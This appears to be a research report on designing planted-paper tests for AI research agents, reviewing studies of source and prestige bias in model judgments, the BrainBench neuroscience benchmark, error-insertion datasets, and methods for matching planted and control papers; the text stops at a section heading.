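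All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas, and they largely agreed on which. The preference could outweigh a real difference in how well the results fitted the request. In pairs where one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose only one, it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred website and the better one came from a website the model tended to avoid. With the websites the other way round, it chose the worse result 2% of the time. These figures are medians across models and areas, so they don't apply to scholarly search alone.

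Websites may differ in ways that the matching missed, but the source label also had an effect of its own. When Song and colleagues kept a result's title and text and changed only its source, every model in every area chose the result more often when it carried the name of a preferred website. Filling in missing information about the results reduced this preference, which suggests that models use the source to guess at the missing information.

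If source labels do sway models, they probably matter most when an agent is deciding which papers to open, because it then has only a title and a short extract. A planted paper from an unfamiliar journal might never get read, and evaluators shouldn't count that as a rejection. A journal's name may have less effect than a website's, though, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences tend to be less skewed among publication venues than among news sources.

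### Prestige labels on papers under review

In several experiments, models reviewed the same real research papers under different author names or affiliations. They mostly favoured prestigious authors, but the effects were often small.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) attributed each of 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Nine models rated the papers from 1 to 10. In 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the paper, the paper received the same rating with either kind of university. When the ratings differed, the one with the highly ranked university was more often higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. It rated rejected papers higher with the highly ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons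 and lower in 7.6%.

The researchers also calculated a finer rating from the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible score, which broke most of the ties. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons by the whole-number rating and in 68.6% by the finer one. But a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of two whole points, so 68.6% shows a consistent bias but not necessarily a large one.

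Source labels sometimes changed a model's decision on a paper. When researchers added an author from a highly ranked university, QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold. Adding an author from a lower-ranked university did the same for 17.5%, so prestige explains only a small part of the effect in that model. Across the four models with reported figures, the gap between the two rates was 2 to 7 percentage points.

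An author's publication record seems to have mattered more than their university. In roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, models rated an author with 100 papers in top venues higher than one with none, and they rarely did the reverse.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) included biology in *Prestige over merit*, but they tested only GPT-4o-mini on ten papers from *PNAS*. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a less prestigious university lowered the paper's quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. On the three biology papers, the editor's score fell by 1.1% and the reviewer's rejection rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, though the increase in rejections could be due to chance. All ten papers had already passed peer review at a selective journal, so prestige had little room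 to change the decisions. It might matter more for a weak paper.

Language models show a similar bias when they rate economics papers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) varied the author names and institutions on 330 papers. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers higher under the names of top male economists or elite institutions than with no names.

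In a part of that study closer to a planted-paper test, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had language models write 120 fake economics papers and asked four models to rate them alongside genuine ones. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent at identifying the fakes as AI-written, but it rated them about half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than papers from the 25 top-ranked journals in the sample. Most of the models rated the fakes the same as or slightly below papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals.

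The half point is uncertain because it includes an adjustment for length, and the fakes averaged 1,427 words against about 12,300 across all the papers. Still, GPT-4o mini evidently did not rate papers lower for signs of machine writing. An agent that behaved this way would overlook the giveaway that evaluators worry about most, and might even prefer the planted papers for their fluent prose.

### From chats and tables to a corpus of papers

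The reviewing experiments and the scholarly part of Song and colleagues' study used real papers, but none tested whether a label makes a model overlook a scientific defect. The reviewing experiments changed the names on papers but not the science, so they can't show whether an agent would miss the old seed batch more often if the lettuce paper came from Harvard. The experiments with chats, invented scenarios and tables controlled the evidence more tightly, but each source's case took up only a few lines. A full paper gives an agent more to check and more places to miss a fault.

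Of these effects, the influence of impressive methods and statistics seems the most likely to carry over to papers, which contain far more of this material than chat messages do. A planted paper is also often the only one in the corpus to report its result, and the analyst's presentation had the most influence in that situation. Status labels may matter less, though the measures are too different for a strict comparison. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, presenting the colleague as senior made no measurable difference to the analyst's influence. University labels mostly changed reviews by a few points. Evaluators who have balanced the universities in a corpus could still have a problem if the planted papers report more precise statistics than the controls.

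The Source Preference Index would be easy to use with papers. Suppose the planted lettuce paper reports that soaking raises germination by 45 percentage points, while the sound papers report an average gain of 5 points. An agent that predicts a gain of 13 points scores (13 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.2. Unlike a count of discounted papers, the index measures how much the planted paper influenced the agent. It works only when the planted result differs clearly from the others, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. A low value could mean either that the agent found the defect or that it just sided with the majority.

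Newer models may weigh all these cues differently. The reviewing experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the way models use a cue can change quickly, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol in Zhang and colleagues' study. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect of persuasive cues again for each new model.

Evaluators should also treat persuasive cues differently from giveaways. Learning to spot a journal that evaluators invented doesn't make an agent more useful, but an agent that accepts a flawed comparison between random seeds because the statistics look precise has a weakness that would matter in a laboratory. Removing impressive statistics from every planted paper would hide that weakness. If only some planted papers have them, evaluators should report the hit rate for those papers separately, because a single average would mix the agent's ability to find defects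 with its resistance to persuasive presentation.

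## Can a study's results be changed without leaving other traces?

Altering a real paper avoids most of the cues described so far, but the edits can leave their own traces. If the changed result contradicts the next sentence, an agent can reject the paper just by proofreading it.

Ideally, the original and the altered copy form a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the feature under test, which here is the study's result. BrainBench, a set of 300 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, is a well-documented attempt at this. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used it to compare how well language models and neuroscientists pick out the real result.

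### How the editors changed the results

The abstracts come from 2023 papers in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions and GPT-4 wrote 100. Both left the background and methods alone and changed the main result, for instance by reversing the direction of an effect or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They had to change as little as possible while keeping the abstract coherent, which sometimes meant editing several sentences.

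An invented abstract illustrates the difficulty:

> Growers often soak lettuce seed in salt solution before sowing, but the risks are unclear. We sowed 400 soaked and 400 unsoaked seeds in soil at 35 °C. Soaking reduced germination from 60% to 42%. The decrease was greatest in older seed. Growers in hot regions should therefore avoid salt soaking.

Suppose an editor reverses the result by exchanging the two percentages and replacing "decline" with "increase". The third and fourth sentences now read:

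> Soaking caused a increase in germination, from 42% to 60%. This decrease was greatest in older seed.

A reader who knows nothing about seeds can find the edit. "A increase" is ungrammatical, "this decrease" refers to a decrease that is no longer reported, and the final advice contradicts the result. A consistent version would have "an increase", "this increase" and a conclusion in favour of soaking.

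Luo and colleagues warned GPT-4 about wrong articles and leftover references. They also told it to avoid changes that general reasoning could expose and changes that might also have been true. For example, if a study of learning reports activity in the hippocampus, another brain region, the striatum, may also have been active, so naming it instead would not make the abstract clearly wrong. Their instructions list mistakes GPT-4 had made on earlier attempts, such as editing the first sentence, changing only part of the conclusion, or making one edit that contradicted all the others. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked the finished items.

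### Choosing between two abstracts by perplexity

The researchers did not ask the models which abstract was real. They gave a model each version separately and measured its perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text X with t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]).

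For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among four equally likely options. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

A very small difference in perplexity can decide this choice. Suppose two versions of a 200-token abstract differ in one word, and the model assigns the true word four times the probability of the false one. If all other probabilities are equal, the false version's perplexity is about 0.7% higher (exp(ln 4 / 200) ≈ 1.007).

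An editing slip can outweigh the scientific difference. If a wrong article makes the next word 500 times less likely, it adds ln 500 ≈ 6.2 to the sum in the formula, while the scientific difference adds only ln 4 ≈ 1.4. The model would choose the original even if it assigned the false result four times the probability of the true one.

Harmless rewording can also change an abstract's perplexity. According to *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), rephrasing the same idea shifts perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. That is small when comparing unrelated papers, but it could exceed the perplexity gap between two versions of one abstract that differ in a few words.

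On the 200 expert-made pairs, 15 models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, and 171 neuroscience experts chose it 63.4% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. When only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item were counted, the human figure rose to 66.2%. The model scores are now out of date, because the models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Galactica and Mistral released in 2022 or 2023.

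The task also differs from judging a planted paper because a model in BrainBench saw both versions, while an agent usually finds only one. And "correct" meant only that the journal had published the result. A model can succeed by favouring the result that earlier research would lead it to expect. An agent that judged papers this way would reject a sound study with a surprising result and accept a flawed one with a familiar result. It could accept the lettuce paper with the old seed batch, because a benefit from soaking is not surprising.

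### Did the models recognise the science or the editing?

When the study was still a preprint, neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel questioned its result in *Lit mag Guernica implodes, LLMs beat neuroscientists, CS vs. Philosophy deathmatch* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He suggested that language models may simply be good at recognising the wording changes GPT-4 makes, and asked for a replication with false abstracts written by people.

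That version of the objection doesn't apply to the 81.4%, which comes only from the 200 expert-made pairs. The models did about as well on GPT-4's pairs, which the researchers analysed separately. GPT-4 also had little room to add its own style when making the edits, and eight of its 100 altered abstracts matched an expert's version word for word.

AI-like wording in the altered abstracts might even have lowered the models' scores. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when AI models rewrote personal narratives, average perplexity fell by 22.6% with GPT-5.4, 9.4% with Claude Sonnet and 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since the BrainBench rule selects the abstract with lower perplexity, such wording would tend to make it select the altered one. The comparison is loose, though, because those models rewrote whole texts and GPT-4 changed only a few words.

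But people leave traces too, so a broader form of Hoel's objection still applies. Luo and colleagues have some evidence against it. When they showed the models only the sentences that contained an altered result, without the background and methods, accuracy fell sharply. If errors like "a increase" had revealed the edits, the models should have done nearly as well on the isolated sentences. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when the surrounding text included sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models were using information specific to each study.

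That information doesn't have to be scientific. Removing the context removes the methods and any other text that might conflict with an edited sentence. For example, a model that sees only one sentence at a time can't notice a leftover "this decrease" in the next sentence.

Careful editing can't remove every clash of this kind. The first sentence of the invented abstract mentions the risks of soaking because its authors already knew that soaking had done harm. Editors who must leave the background alone have to keep that sentence. Reversing the result leaves the grammar and logic intact, but an abstract that opens with risks and then reports a benefit is slightly unusual. A model that knows nothing about seeds could still prefer the original because it fits the way scientists introduce bad news.

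The experts had access to the same clues and still scored only 63.4%, so any such traces were probably subtle. People and models also found different items difficult. The rank correlation of item difficulty averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between two models. The models evidently shared a source of information that people used much less. It could be their wide reading in neuroscience or their sensitivity to small irregularities in wording, but the correlations can't show which.

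Another possible explanation is that a model memorised the real abstract during training. The researchers checked for this by comparing each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. BrainBench showed no signs of memorisation, but neither did most scientific papers that were definitely in a model's training data, so this check could easily have missed a memorised abstract.

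A better check was to train GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, from scratch on neuroscience papers published up to 2022. Its training data could not have included the 2023 abstracts, yet the largest version scored 72%. So a model can beat the experts' average without having memorized the abstracts, though memory may have helped the other models.

### Models trained on reversed text

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. At every size, they did about as well as models trained on normal text, and the larger ones beat the human experts. The reversed-text models had higher perplexities overall, but this did not make them worse at choosing between two versions of an abstract.

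The researchers conclude that such models can learn predictive patterns from any sufficiently structured input, whether or not it resembles human language. On this reading, the link between a study's methods and its results is a pattern that survives reversal, so the finding is compatible with real knowledge of neuroscience. A sceptic could argue that the model may only be registering which words tend to occur together, including any traces of editing, because working back from the conclusion to the methods is not predicting an outcome from an experimental design.

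A later proof suggests that the finding supports neither reading. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, start from a basic rule of probability. For two tokens a and b,

p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b | a) = p(b) × p(a | b).

The probability of a text is the same whatever order its tokens are taken in to calculate it. A model that had learned the true probabilities would therefore give a text the same perplexity forwards and backwards. It would also make the same choices on BrainBench in both directions, whether those choices depended on neuroscience or on a leftover phrase such as "this decrease".

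The proof doesn't strictly cover the 2024 experiment, because reversing the text character by character produced a different set of tokens and the set-up ignored the probability of the first token in each text. The 2025 team corrected both problems and trained new models. The forward and backward models again did not differ significantly on BrainBench, and their perplexities were almost perfectly correlated. In 2024, the backward models had agreed less than the forward models with human experts about which items were hard. In the corrected experiment, both agreed with the experts only weakly, and to about the same degree.

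### Later tests that alter whole papers

A direct way to separate the effects of faulty science from the effects of editing is to compare the original paper and its faulty copy with a third version, edited without changing the science. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with 133 papers on AI and language processing. GPT-4o-mini made 391 faulty copies. In some, it weakened a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. In others, it added an unsupported result to a conclusion or turned a correlation into a causal claim.

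Another model made 540 harmless copies by switching between active and passive voice or British and American spelling, adding small language errors, or changing the layout. The faulty and harmless copies differed from the originals by roughly similar amounts of text. If an AI reviewer responds to the science, its reviews should change more for the faulty copies than for the harmless ones.

None of the 12 AI reviewers passed this test. Their reviews of faulty and harmless copies did not differ significantly in how much they discussed soundness, how positive they were or what score they gave. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the fault produced clear differences, so the method could have detected a real reaction.

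The harmless copies were essential to this conclusion because reviews of an original and of its harmless copy shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the reviewer. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have mistaken ordinary variation for a response to the fault.

The control is still imperfect, because changing the spelling in randomly chosen paragraphs does not leave the same traces as changing a result. A closer match would have the same model reword the same sentence without altering its meaning, for example as "Germination fell from 60% to 42% after soaking" in the lettuce abstract. The reviewers were also older systems, based on models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. When people checked 92 of the faulty copies, they judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness but only 79% were minimal.

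Another approach is to make many edits and discard the obvious ones. *FLAWS*, a test set, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as editors. Each model identified a paper's main claims and inserted an error that undermined one of them, changing several passages if necessary to keep the text consistent. A fresh copy of the same model then removed errors that were obvious or seemed too easy, and tried to find the rest. After this filtering, 39% of Gemini's errors but only 7% of GPT-5's remained. People checked 118 of the finished items and found no surface inconsistencies.

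The filter can remove clumsy edits as well as scientific errors that are easy to spot, but it complicates comparisons between models. When allowed to name ten suspicious passages per paper, GPT-5 found 44% of the errors Gemini inserted and 31% of its own. The lower figure doesn't rule out that models recognise their own edits, because the filter had already removed the GPT-5 errors that GPT-5 could find. *FLAWS* sensibly excludes models' results on their own errors when it ranks them.

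Some tests allow contradictions that BrainBench's rules would forbid. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. A program accepted an edit only if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once, the replacement changed it, the citation labels stayed the same and the document still compiled. These checks did not ensure that the rest of the paper agreed with the edit. In one abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, while the body of the paper still reported 14.

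Current systems are good at finding such errors. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of all inserted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. In astrophysics, it caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of those that misrepresented a cited work. The numerical errors mostly contradicted something else in the paper, whereas catching a misrepresented citation usually requires knowing or looking up what the cited paper reports. The types of error differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that internal contradictions explain much of the high score.

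It is fair to include contradictions in a test of reviewing, since real authors make them and reviewers should catch them. In a planted-paper test, the evaluators want to know whether the agent understood the experiment, but a contradiction can let it reject the study just by comparing two numbers.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on unedited copies to measure false alarms, and for most systems under 10% of the criticisms were clearly wrong. But unedited copies can't show whether a system reacts to editing itself, because they contain no edits. This limitation matters less here than in a test that only counts rejected papers, because a review earned credit only if it identified the specific error.

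Methods and statistics are harder to alter consistently than results, because more of the paper depends on them. If an editor changes the number of seeds in the lettuce study, the percentages, error bars and statistical tests may all need to change. Litvak's deletions in psychology papers partly avoid this problem. One paper is missing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main outcome, and another is missing a statistical transformation that its analysis required.

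Deleting a detail from a paper can leave a trace, because the rest of the paper may still refer to it. A deletion also doesn't necessarily make the science wrong. If a planted paper on lettuce omits the age of the seed, the researchers might still have used a single fresh batch, so an agent that asks for the age has judged the paper better than one that declares the result false.

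## How can planted and control papers be matched in everything but the science?

Even careful editing can't remove every difference between invented and published papers, but evaluators don't need it to, because a cue gives planted papers away only if it is more common among them than among the controls. If half of the papers in each group read as machine-written, an agent that rejects machine-sounding prose will reject half of each group, so its hit rate will equal its false-alarm rate.

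### Crossing the flaw with the cues

A crossed design applies this idea to several cues at once by including every combination equally often. Suppose evaluators assemble 160 papers on seed treatment and vary whether the science is sound, whether a scientist or a language model drafted the prose, and whether the citation record is strong or weak. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells of 20 papers each.

| Prose | Citation record | Sound papers | Flawed papers |
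|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by a scientist | Strong | 20 | 20 |
| Drafted by a scientist | Weak | 20 | 20 |
| Drafted by a model | Strong | 20 | 20 |
| Drafted by a model | Weak | 20 | 20 |

The 80 flawed papers are the planted papers and the 80 sound ones are the controls, even if the evaluators fabricated both. An agent that judges only by prose and record can only choose which rows to reject. If it rejects k of the four rows, it rejects 20k of the 80 planted papers and 20k of the 80 controls. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both k/4, so no rule based on these two cues beats chance.

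Cues need to be balanced in combination as well as separately. Suppose 40 planted papers combine model-drafted prose with a strong record, 40 combine a scientist's prose with a weak record, and the controls are split evenly between the other two combinations. Half of each group is then model-drafted and half has a strong record, so neither cue alone helps distinguish planted papers from controls, but together they identify every planted paper.

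The design also lets evaluators measure how a cue affects the agent, for example by comparing hit rates on the 40 planted papers with strong records and the 40 with weak ones. If both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40) ≈ 0.11. A gap of less than about 22 percentage points (two standard errors) could easily be due to chance, so detecting smaller effects requires more papers.

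Zhu and colleagues built part of such a design. For each of 100 research tasks, they fixed one false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, crossing three levels of institutional prestige with four formats. Across six agent set-ups, an average of 61% of final reports adopted the conclusion when it came in papers from prestigious institutions, compared with 46% for papers from low-prestige institutions and 37.5% for social media posts from prestigious ones. But every document was false, and without the column of sound papers, an agent that distrusted all posts would look careful even if it couldn't tell a sound post from a false one.

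Their pilot also shows that a text generator can add cues nobody planned. GLM-5, one of the models they tried, credited a document to a "Dr. Elena Rostova" although the instructions named only an institution. The researchers chose another model after reading samples from four. Evaluators should also check every finished paper against the cell it belongs to.

There may not be enough suitable published papers to fill every cell. If evaluators can find only 12 for one cell, a balanced design can use only 12 in each, or 96 in total. *When More is Less* (2023) describes the same loss of data in medicine, where a model can use the hospital as a shortcut for the disease. Discarding data to make the disease equally common at two hospitals often, but not always, improved performance on the worst-served group.

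### Deciding by lot which papers get the flaw

Crossing balances only the cues that evaluators have thought of. In the opinion paper *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing will never be enough, because more powerful models keep exploiting smaller correlations. Even balancing every individual word in a dataset would leave other correlations.

Random assignment helps with cues that nobody has listed. Evaluators first prepare 160 sound papers, 40 for each combination of prose and record, and then draw lots to choose which 20 of each 40 get the flaw. The writers can't treat the planted papers differently, because nobody knows which ones they are until the draw. After that, only inserting the flaw can create a systematic difference between planted and control papers.

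Random assignment balances the groups only on average. If half of all the papers have some feature, the difference in its frequency between two groups of 80 has a standard error of √(0.25/80 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.08. A gap of 10 percentage points would be unremarkable, and a gap of more than about 16 would occur in roughly one draw in 20. It therefore makes sense to balance known cues exactly and randomize the rest.

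Evaluators should also settle the cells, the flaws and the scoring before they run any agent, so that nobody can adjust the corpus to produce a more interesting result. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures whether models ignore dubious sources, settled its topics and invented entities in advance.

A version of the design that takes less work starts with only 20 studies and writes each one in all eight versions. Versions of the same study can't share a corpus, because an agent could compare them. The evaluators therefore make eight corpora, each containing one version of every study, and vary which version goes where. Differences in difficulty between studies then cancel out. Specialists also have less to judge. If two specialists spend 45 minutes each on every paper, 160 separate studies take 240 hours. Twenty studies in a sound and a flawed version take 60 hours, plus a quicker check that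 the restyled copies make the same claims.

The planted and control papers alone would be too few to make an agent search, so evaluators would need to add background papers. Suppose they add 840 published papers to 80 planted papers and 80 matched controls. An agent that recognises and discounts all 160 test papers would have a hit rate of 100%. It would also discount only 80 of the 920 papers that weren't planted, so its false-alarm rate would be 9%, which looks excellent. But its false-alarm rate among the matched controls would be 100%, which shows that it can't tell sound papers from flawed ones. Evaluators should therefore report the false-alarm rate for the matched controls separately.

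### Altering real papers or inventing a literature

An altered paper keeps the figures, detail and unevenness of real research, but an agent's model may have memorized the original. *FLAWS* reduced this risk by altering conference papers first posted after January 2025. Four of the five models it tested have stated training cutoffs no later than that month. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a cutoff of March 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers. Newer models have probably been trained on many more, so a corpus of altered papers needs replacing about as often as the models do.

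Altering papers can also waste a lot of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 4,025 errors for *FLAWS* and GPT-5 generated 9,154, but only 32% and 5% of these, respectively, passed the filters and ended up in a paper that compiled. The control papers also need checking.

If the literature is invented, an agent has no original papers to remember, and the people who create it decide what is true. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) uses a method called RIKER, which fills a database with invented facts and generates documents from it. Every question has a known answer, and a new random seed produces a fresh corpus. In *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization*, Jacobson, Xie and colleagues (2026) similarly generated short scientific papers on two fictional materials, drakorium and aetherium. They used known equations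 with random noise and varied the papers' style, length and structure.

Invented names can coincide with real ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes made-up place names modelled on the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers discarded any that appeared in a geographical database and screened the rest with web searches, but they could not guarantee that the names were absent from the models' training data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert invented newspapers by taking common patterns from real titles, such as "The … Herald", and filling them with fictional places. Evaluators could invent journals in the same way. An agent may realise that the journals don't exist, but this doesn't help it find the flawed papers if the controls come from the same journals.

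Matching documents this closely can make them less realistic. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that their invented websites may be more uniform in style than the real web, and the average article length in their four worlds ranged only from 595 to 601 words. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting research, reports that real publishing varied with the seasons but a simulated literature did not. Citation networks are also hard to imitate. As the simulation ran, one measure of how tightly citations cluster moved towards its real value, but this happened because simulated papers cited unrelated works together and later ones repeated the combination. A citation network can therefore become less realistic even as one statistic improves.

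Too much invention would also defeat the purpose of the test. Nobody knows how drakorium behaves, so an agent can judge an experiment on it only by general principles. With lettuce, the agent can also draw on facts such as the poor germination of old seed. A good compromise is to invent the studies, authors, journals and plant varieties but keep the biology real.

### Giving the controls harmless edits

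If evaluators alter real papers and leave the controls untouched, any trace of editing marks a planted paper. Harmless edits to the controls can remove this cue, but only if they resemble the harmful ones. Dycke and Gurevych's study had an average of 2.6 edits in the faulty copies and 5.8 in the harmless ones. If edit counts followed a bell curve in each group, with the reported standard deviations of about 1.6, counting edits alone would classify about 84% of copies correctly. An agent can't count edits without the original, but each edit could leave a trace.

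Planted and control papers match more closely when the same passage is edited in both. Suppose a paper on soaking lettuce seed says that the soaked and unsoaked batches were both fresh. The harmful edit changes only the unsoaked batch to three-year-old seed, while the harmless edit changes both batches. One model can make both edits in the same sentence, and both require new germination rates because old seed germinates less well.

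Harmless edits to the controls also make it less useful for an agent to remember the original papers. The agent may recall that a study reported a different germination rate, but it will notice similar discrepancies in the edited controls. These edits require an extra check by specialists to confirm that each one is harmless.

### One process and one index

In an invented literature, the same people, models and instructions should produce both the planted and the control papers. In a 2019 study of machine-written news by Schuster and colleagues, a detector told true answers from false ones 83% of the time when people had written the true answers and a model the false ones, but only 71% of the time when the same model wrote both. For the part of the study that edited articles, the researchers deleted as many negations as they added, so counting an article's negations could not help a detector.

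Producing planted and control papers by the same process can make the whole corpus look artificial. If one model writes all 160 papers, an agent may decide that none of them is trustworthy. Its false-alarm rate will then be high, even though its suspicion is partly correct because every paper is fabricated. Using two prose styles reduces this problem a little. Evaluators can also tell the agent in advance that AI may have helped write any paper in the collection.

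The papers' records in the search index need to match as well, because the agent sees a paper's record before reading the paper. Fixed collections already exist for testing research agents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with documents that people have checked, including some that look relevant but don't help. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a frozen set of 1,062 documents with a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.

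Only 656 of those documents, or 62%, have full text, and the others have a title, an abstract and a snippet. Suppose evaluators took 80 controls from such a collection and added 80 planted papers that all had full text. About 49 of the controls would also have full text, so a paper with full text would have a 62% chance (80/129) of being planted, instead of 50%. A paper without full text would certainly be a control.

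One program should create the records for both planted and control papers by the same rules. It should convert all files the same way, leave out full text or figures equally often in both groups, and assign citation counts according to each paper's cell. It should also answer every lookup the agent can make, such as a request for an author's other papers. The records have to agree with the documents. If a planted paper's record lists 30 citations but nothing in the corpus cites it, some controls should have the same mismatch.

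Search rank can also be a shortcut. In Shah and Ozgur's test, an agent that skipped the top result would have avoided the false article every time. They recognized this risk with their human participants and didn't tell them when a false article was present. Zhu and colleagues found that rank made little difference to their agents, which adopted the false conclusion in 64.5% to 66.2% of reports wherever the misleading documents appeared. Still, researchers can easily check that planted and control papers rank equally high on average.

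The table compares the costs of these choices.

| Choice | Realism | Expert labour | Exposure through remembered originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered real papers | High, apart from the edits | High, because specialists must check both the edits and the controls | High, and rises as new models appear |
| Invented literature | Lower, with uniform prose and a thin citation history | High while designing the studies, lower for each new corpus | None unless the corpus leaks |
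| Harmless edits to controls | Slightly lower, because no paper is untouched | One more check for every control | Remains, but affects both groups |
| One production process | Lower, because a real literature has many sources | Low | No effect |
| One closed index | Lower, because the agent can't use the web | Low, though it takes programming | Blocks lookups but not memory |

For most tests, invented studies of real biology seem best, with planted and control papers made by the same process and placed in a closed index. Evaluators could add a smaller set of recent papers that have been altered, with edited controls, to see whether the results hold for more realistic documents.

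### Choosing a flaw that experts agree on

Matching the papers is useless if specialists disagree about which ones are flawed. Dycke and Gurevych report that 90% of edits damaged soundness, but this figure uses the majority verdict where several people judged the same edit, which hides their disagreement. The annotators' agreement on that question was only 0.20 on Goldstein's S, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, S = 2a − 1, where a is the share of judgements that agree, so 0.20 means 60% agreement. Some of the disagreements were over edits that only inserted the word "significant".

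*FLAWS* did better by aiming errors at a paper's main claims. Reviewers judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid, and where two people judged the same errors, they always agreed. The invalid ones mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. Agreement might be lower among people reading the papers for the first time, because judging a known insertion is easier than finding a flaw unprompted.

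Evaluators can test a flaw by giving each specialist either the sound or the flawed version of a study, unlabelled, and asking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and, if not, why. No specialist should see both versions. The study is suitable if the specialists accept the sound version and reject the flawed one for the intended reason.

The evidence for the flaw also has to be in the corpus. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* does this for ordinary literature searches by including every paper an agent ought to cite, so a missing citation is always a failure to find or use the evidence. In the seed papers, the methods section should give the ages of both batches. A harder test could split the evidence between two documents. For instance, a planted paper might measure soil temperature with a thermometer that another paper in the corpus found to read five degrees too low. The controls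 would then need to use a different thermometer, and the corpus would need a paper reporting that it is accurate.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a complex language task, no simple feature should predict the answer by itself. The seed-age flaw can meet this standard. Suppose fresh seed germinates 80% of the time, three-year-old seed germinates 40% of the time, and soaking adds 5 percentage points to either.

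| Soaked seed | Unsoaked seed | Germination, unsoaked | Germination, soaked | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 80% | 85% | Sound |
| Three years old | Three years old | 40% | 45% | Sound |
| Fresh | Three years old | 40% | 85% | Flawed |
| Three years old | Fresh | 80% | 45% | Flawed |

If the four kinds of study are equally common, each age and germination rate appears as often in sound papers as in flawed ones, so the agent can't identify a flawed paper from the phrase "three years old" alone. It has to compare the two ages and know why the difference matters.

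The one remaining difference is effect size. The sound studies all report a gain of 5 points, while the flawed ones report a gain of 45 or a loss of 35, so an agent could catch the flawed ones by rejecting any paper with a large effect. Evaluators can't shrink the flawed studies' effects much without making the flaw trivial, but they can add sound studies of other treatments whose true effects are large. They can also let flawed studies outnumber sound ones on some questions, so that siding with the majority doesn't always work.

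### Side effects that matching can't remove

Some flaws visibly change a paper in ways that no sound paper can match. If a planted study of seed soaking has no unsoaked seeds for comparison, its results table has one column where a sound study's has two. An agent could learn to reject one-column tables without understanding why a comparison matters. Evaluators can't give the control papers one-column tables, because a study without a comparison group would be unsound too.

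Other side effects are only tendencies. In Schuster and colleagues' news study, for example, false answers tended to be longer. Evaluators can limit the comparison to answers of similar length, but this removes the long false answers, and the ones left are no longer typical of false answers.

Matching can also remove too much. Schwartz and Stanovsky warn that a perfectly balanced dataset may lose useful information about the world along with the shortcuts. For example, a competent reader trusts small trials less than large ones because they are less reliable. If evaluators make small trials equally common among sound and flawed papers, that reader gets no credit for this judgment. Evaluators therefore need to decide beforehand which features belong to the science and leave those unbalanced.

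Flaws with unavoidable side effects can still be worth including. A missing comparison group, for example, is a common and serious fault. Evaluators should report the hit rate for these flaws separately and rely mainly on flaws that a single feature can't reveal.

### Keeping the papers contained

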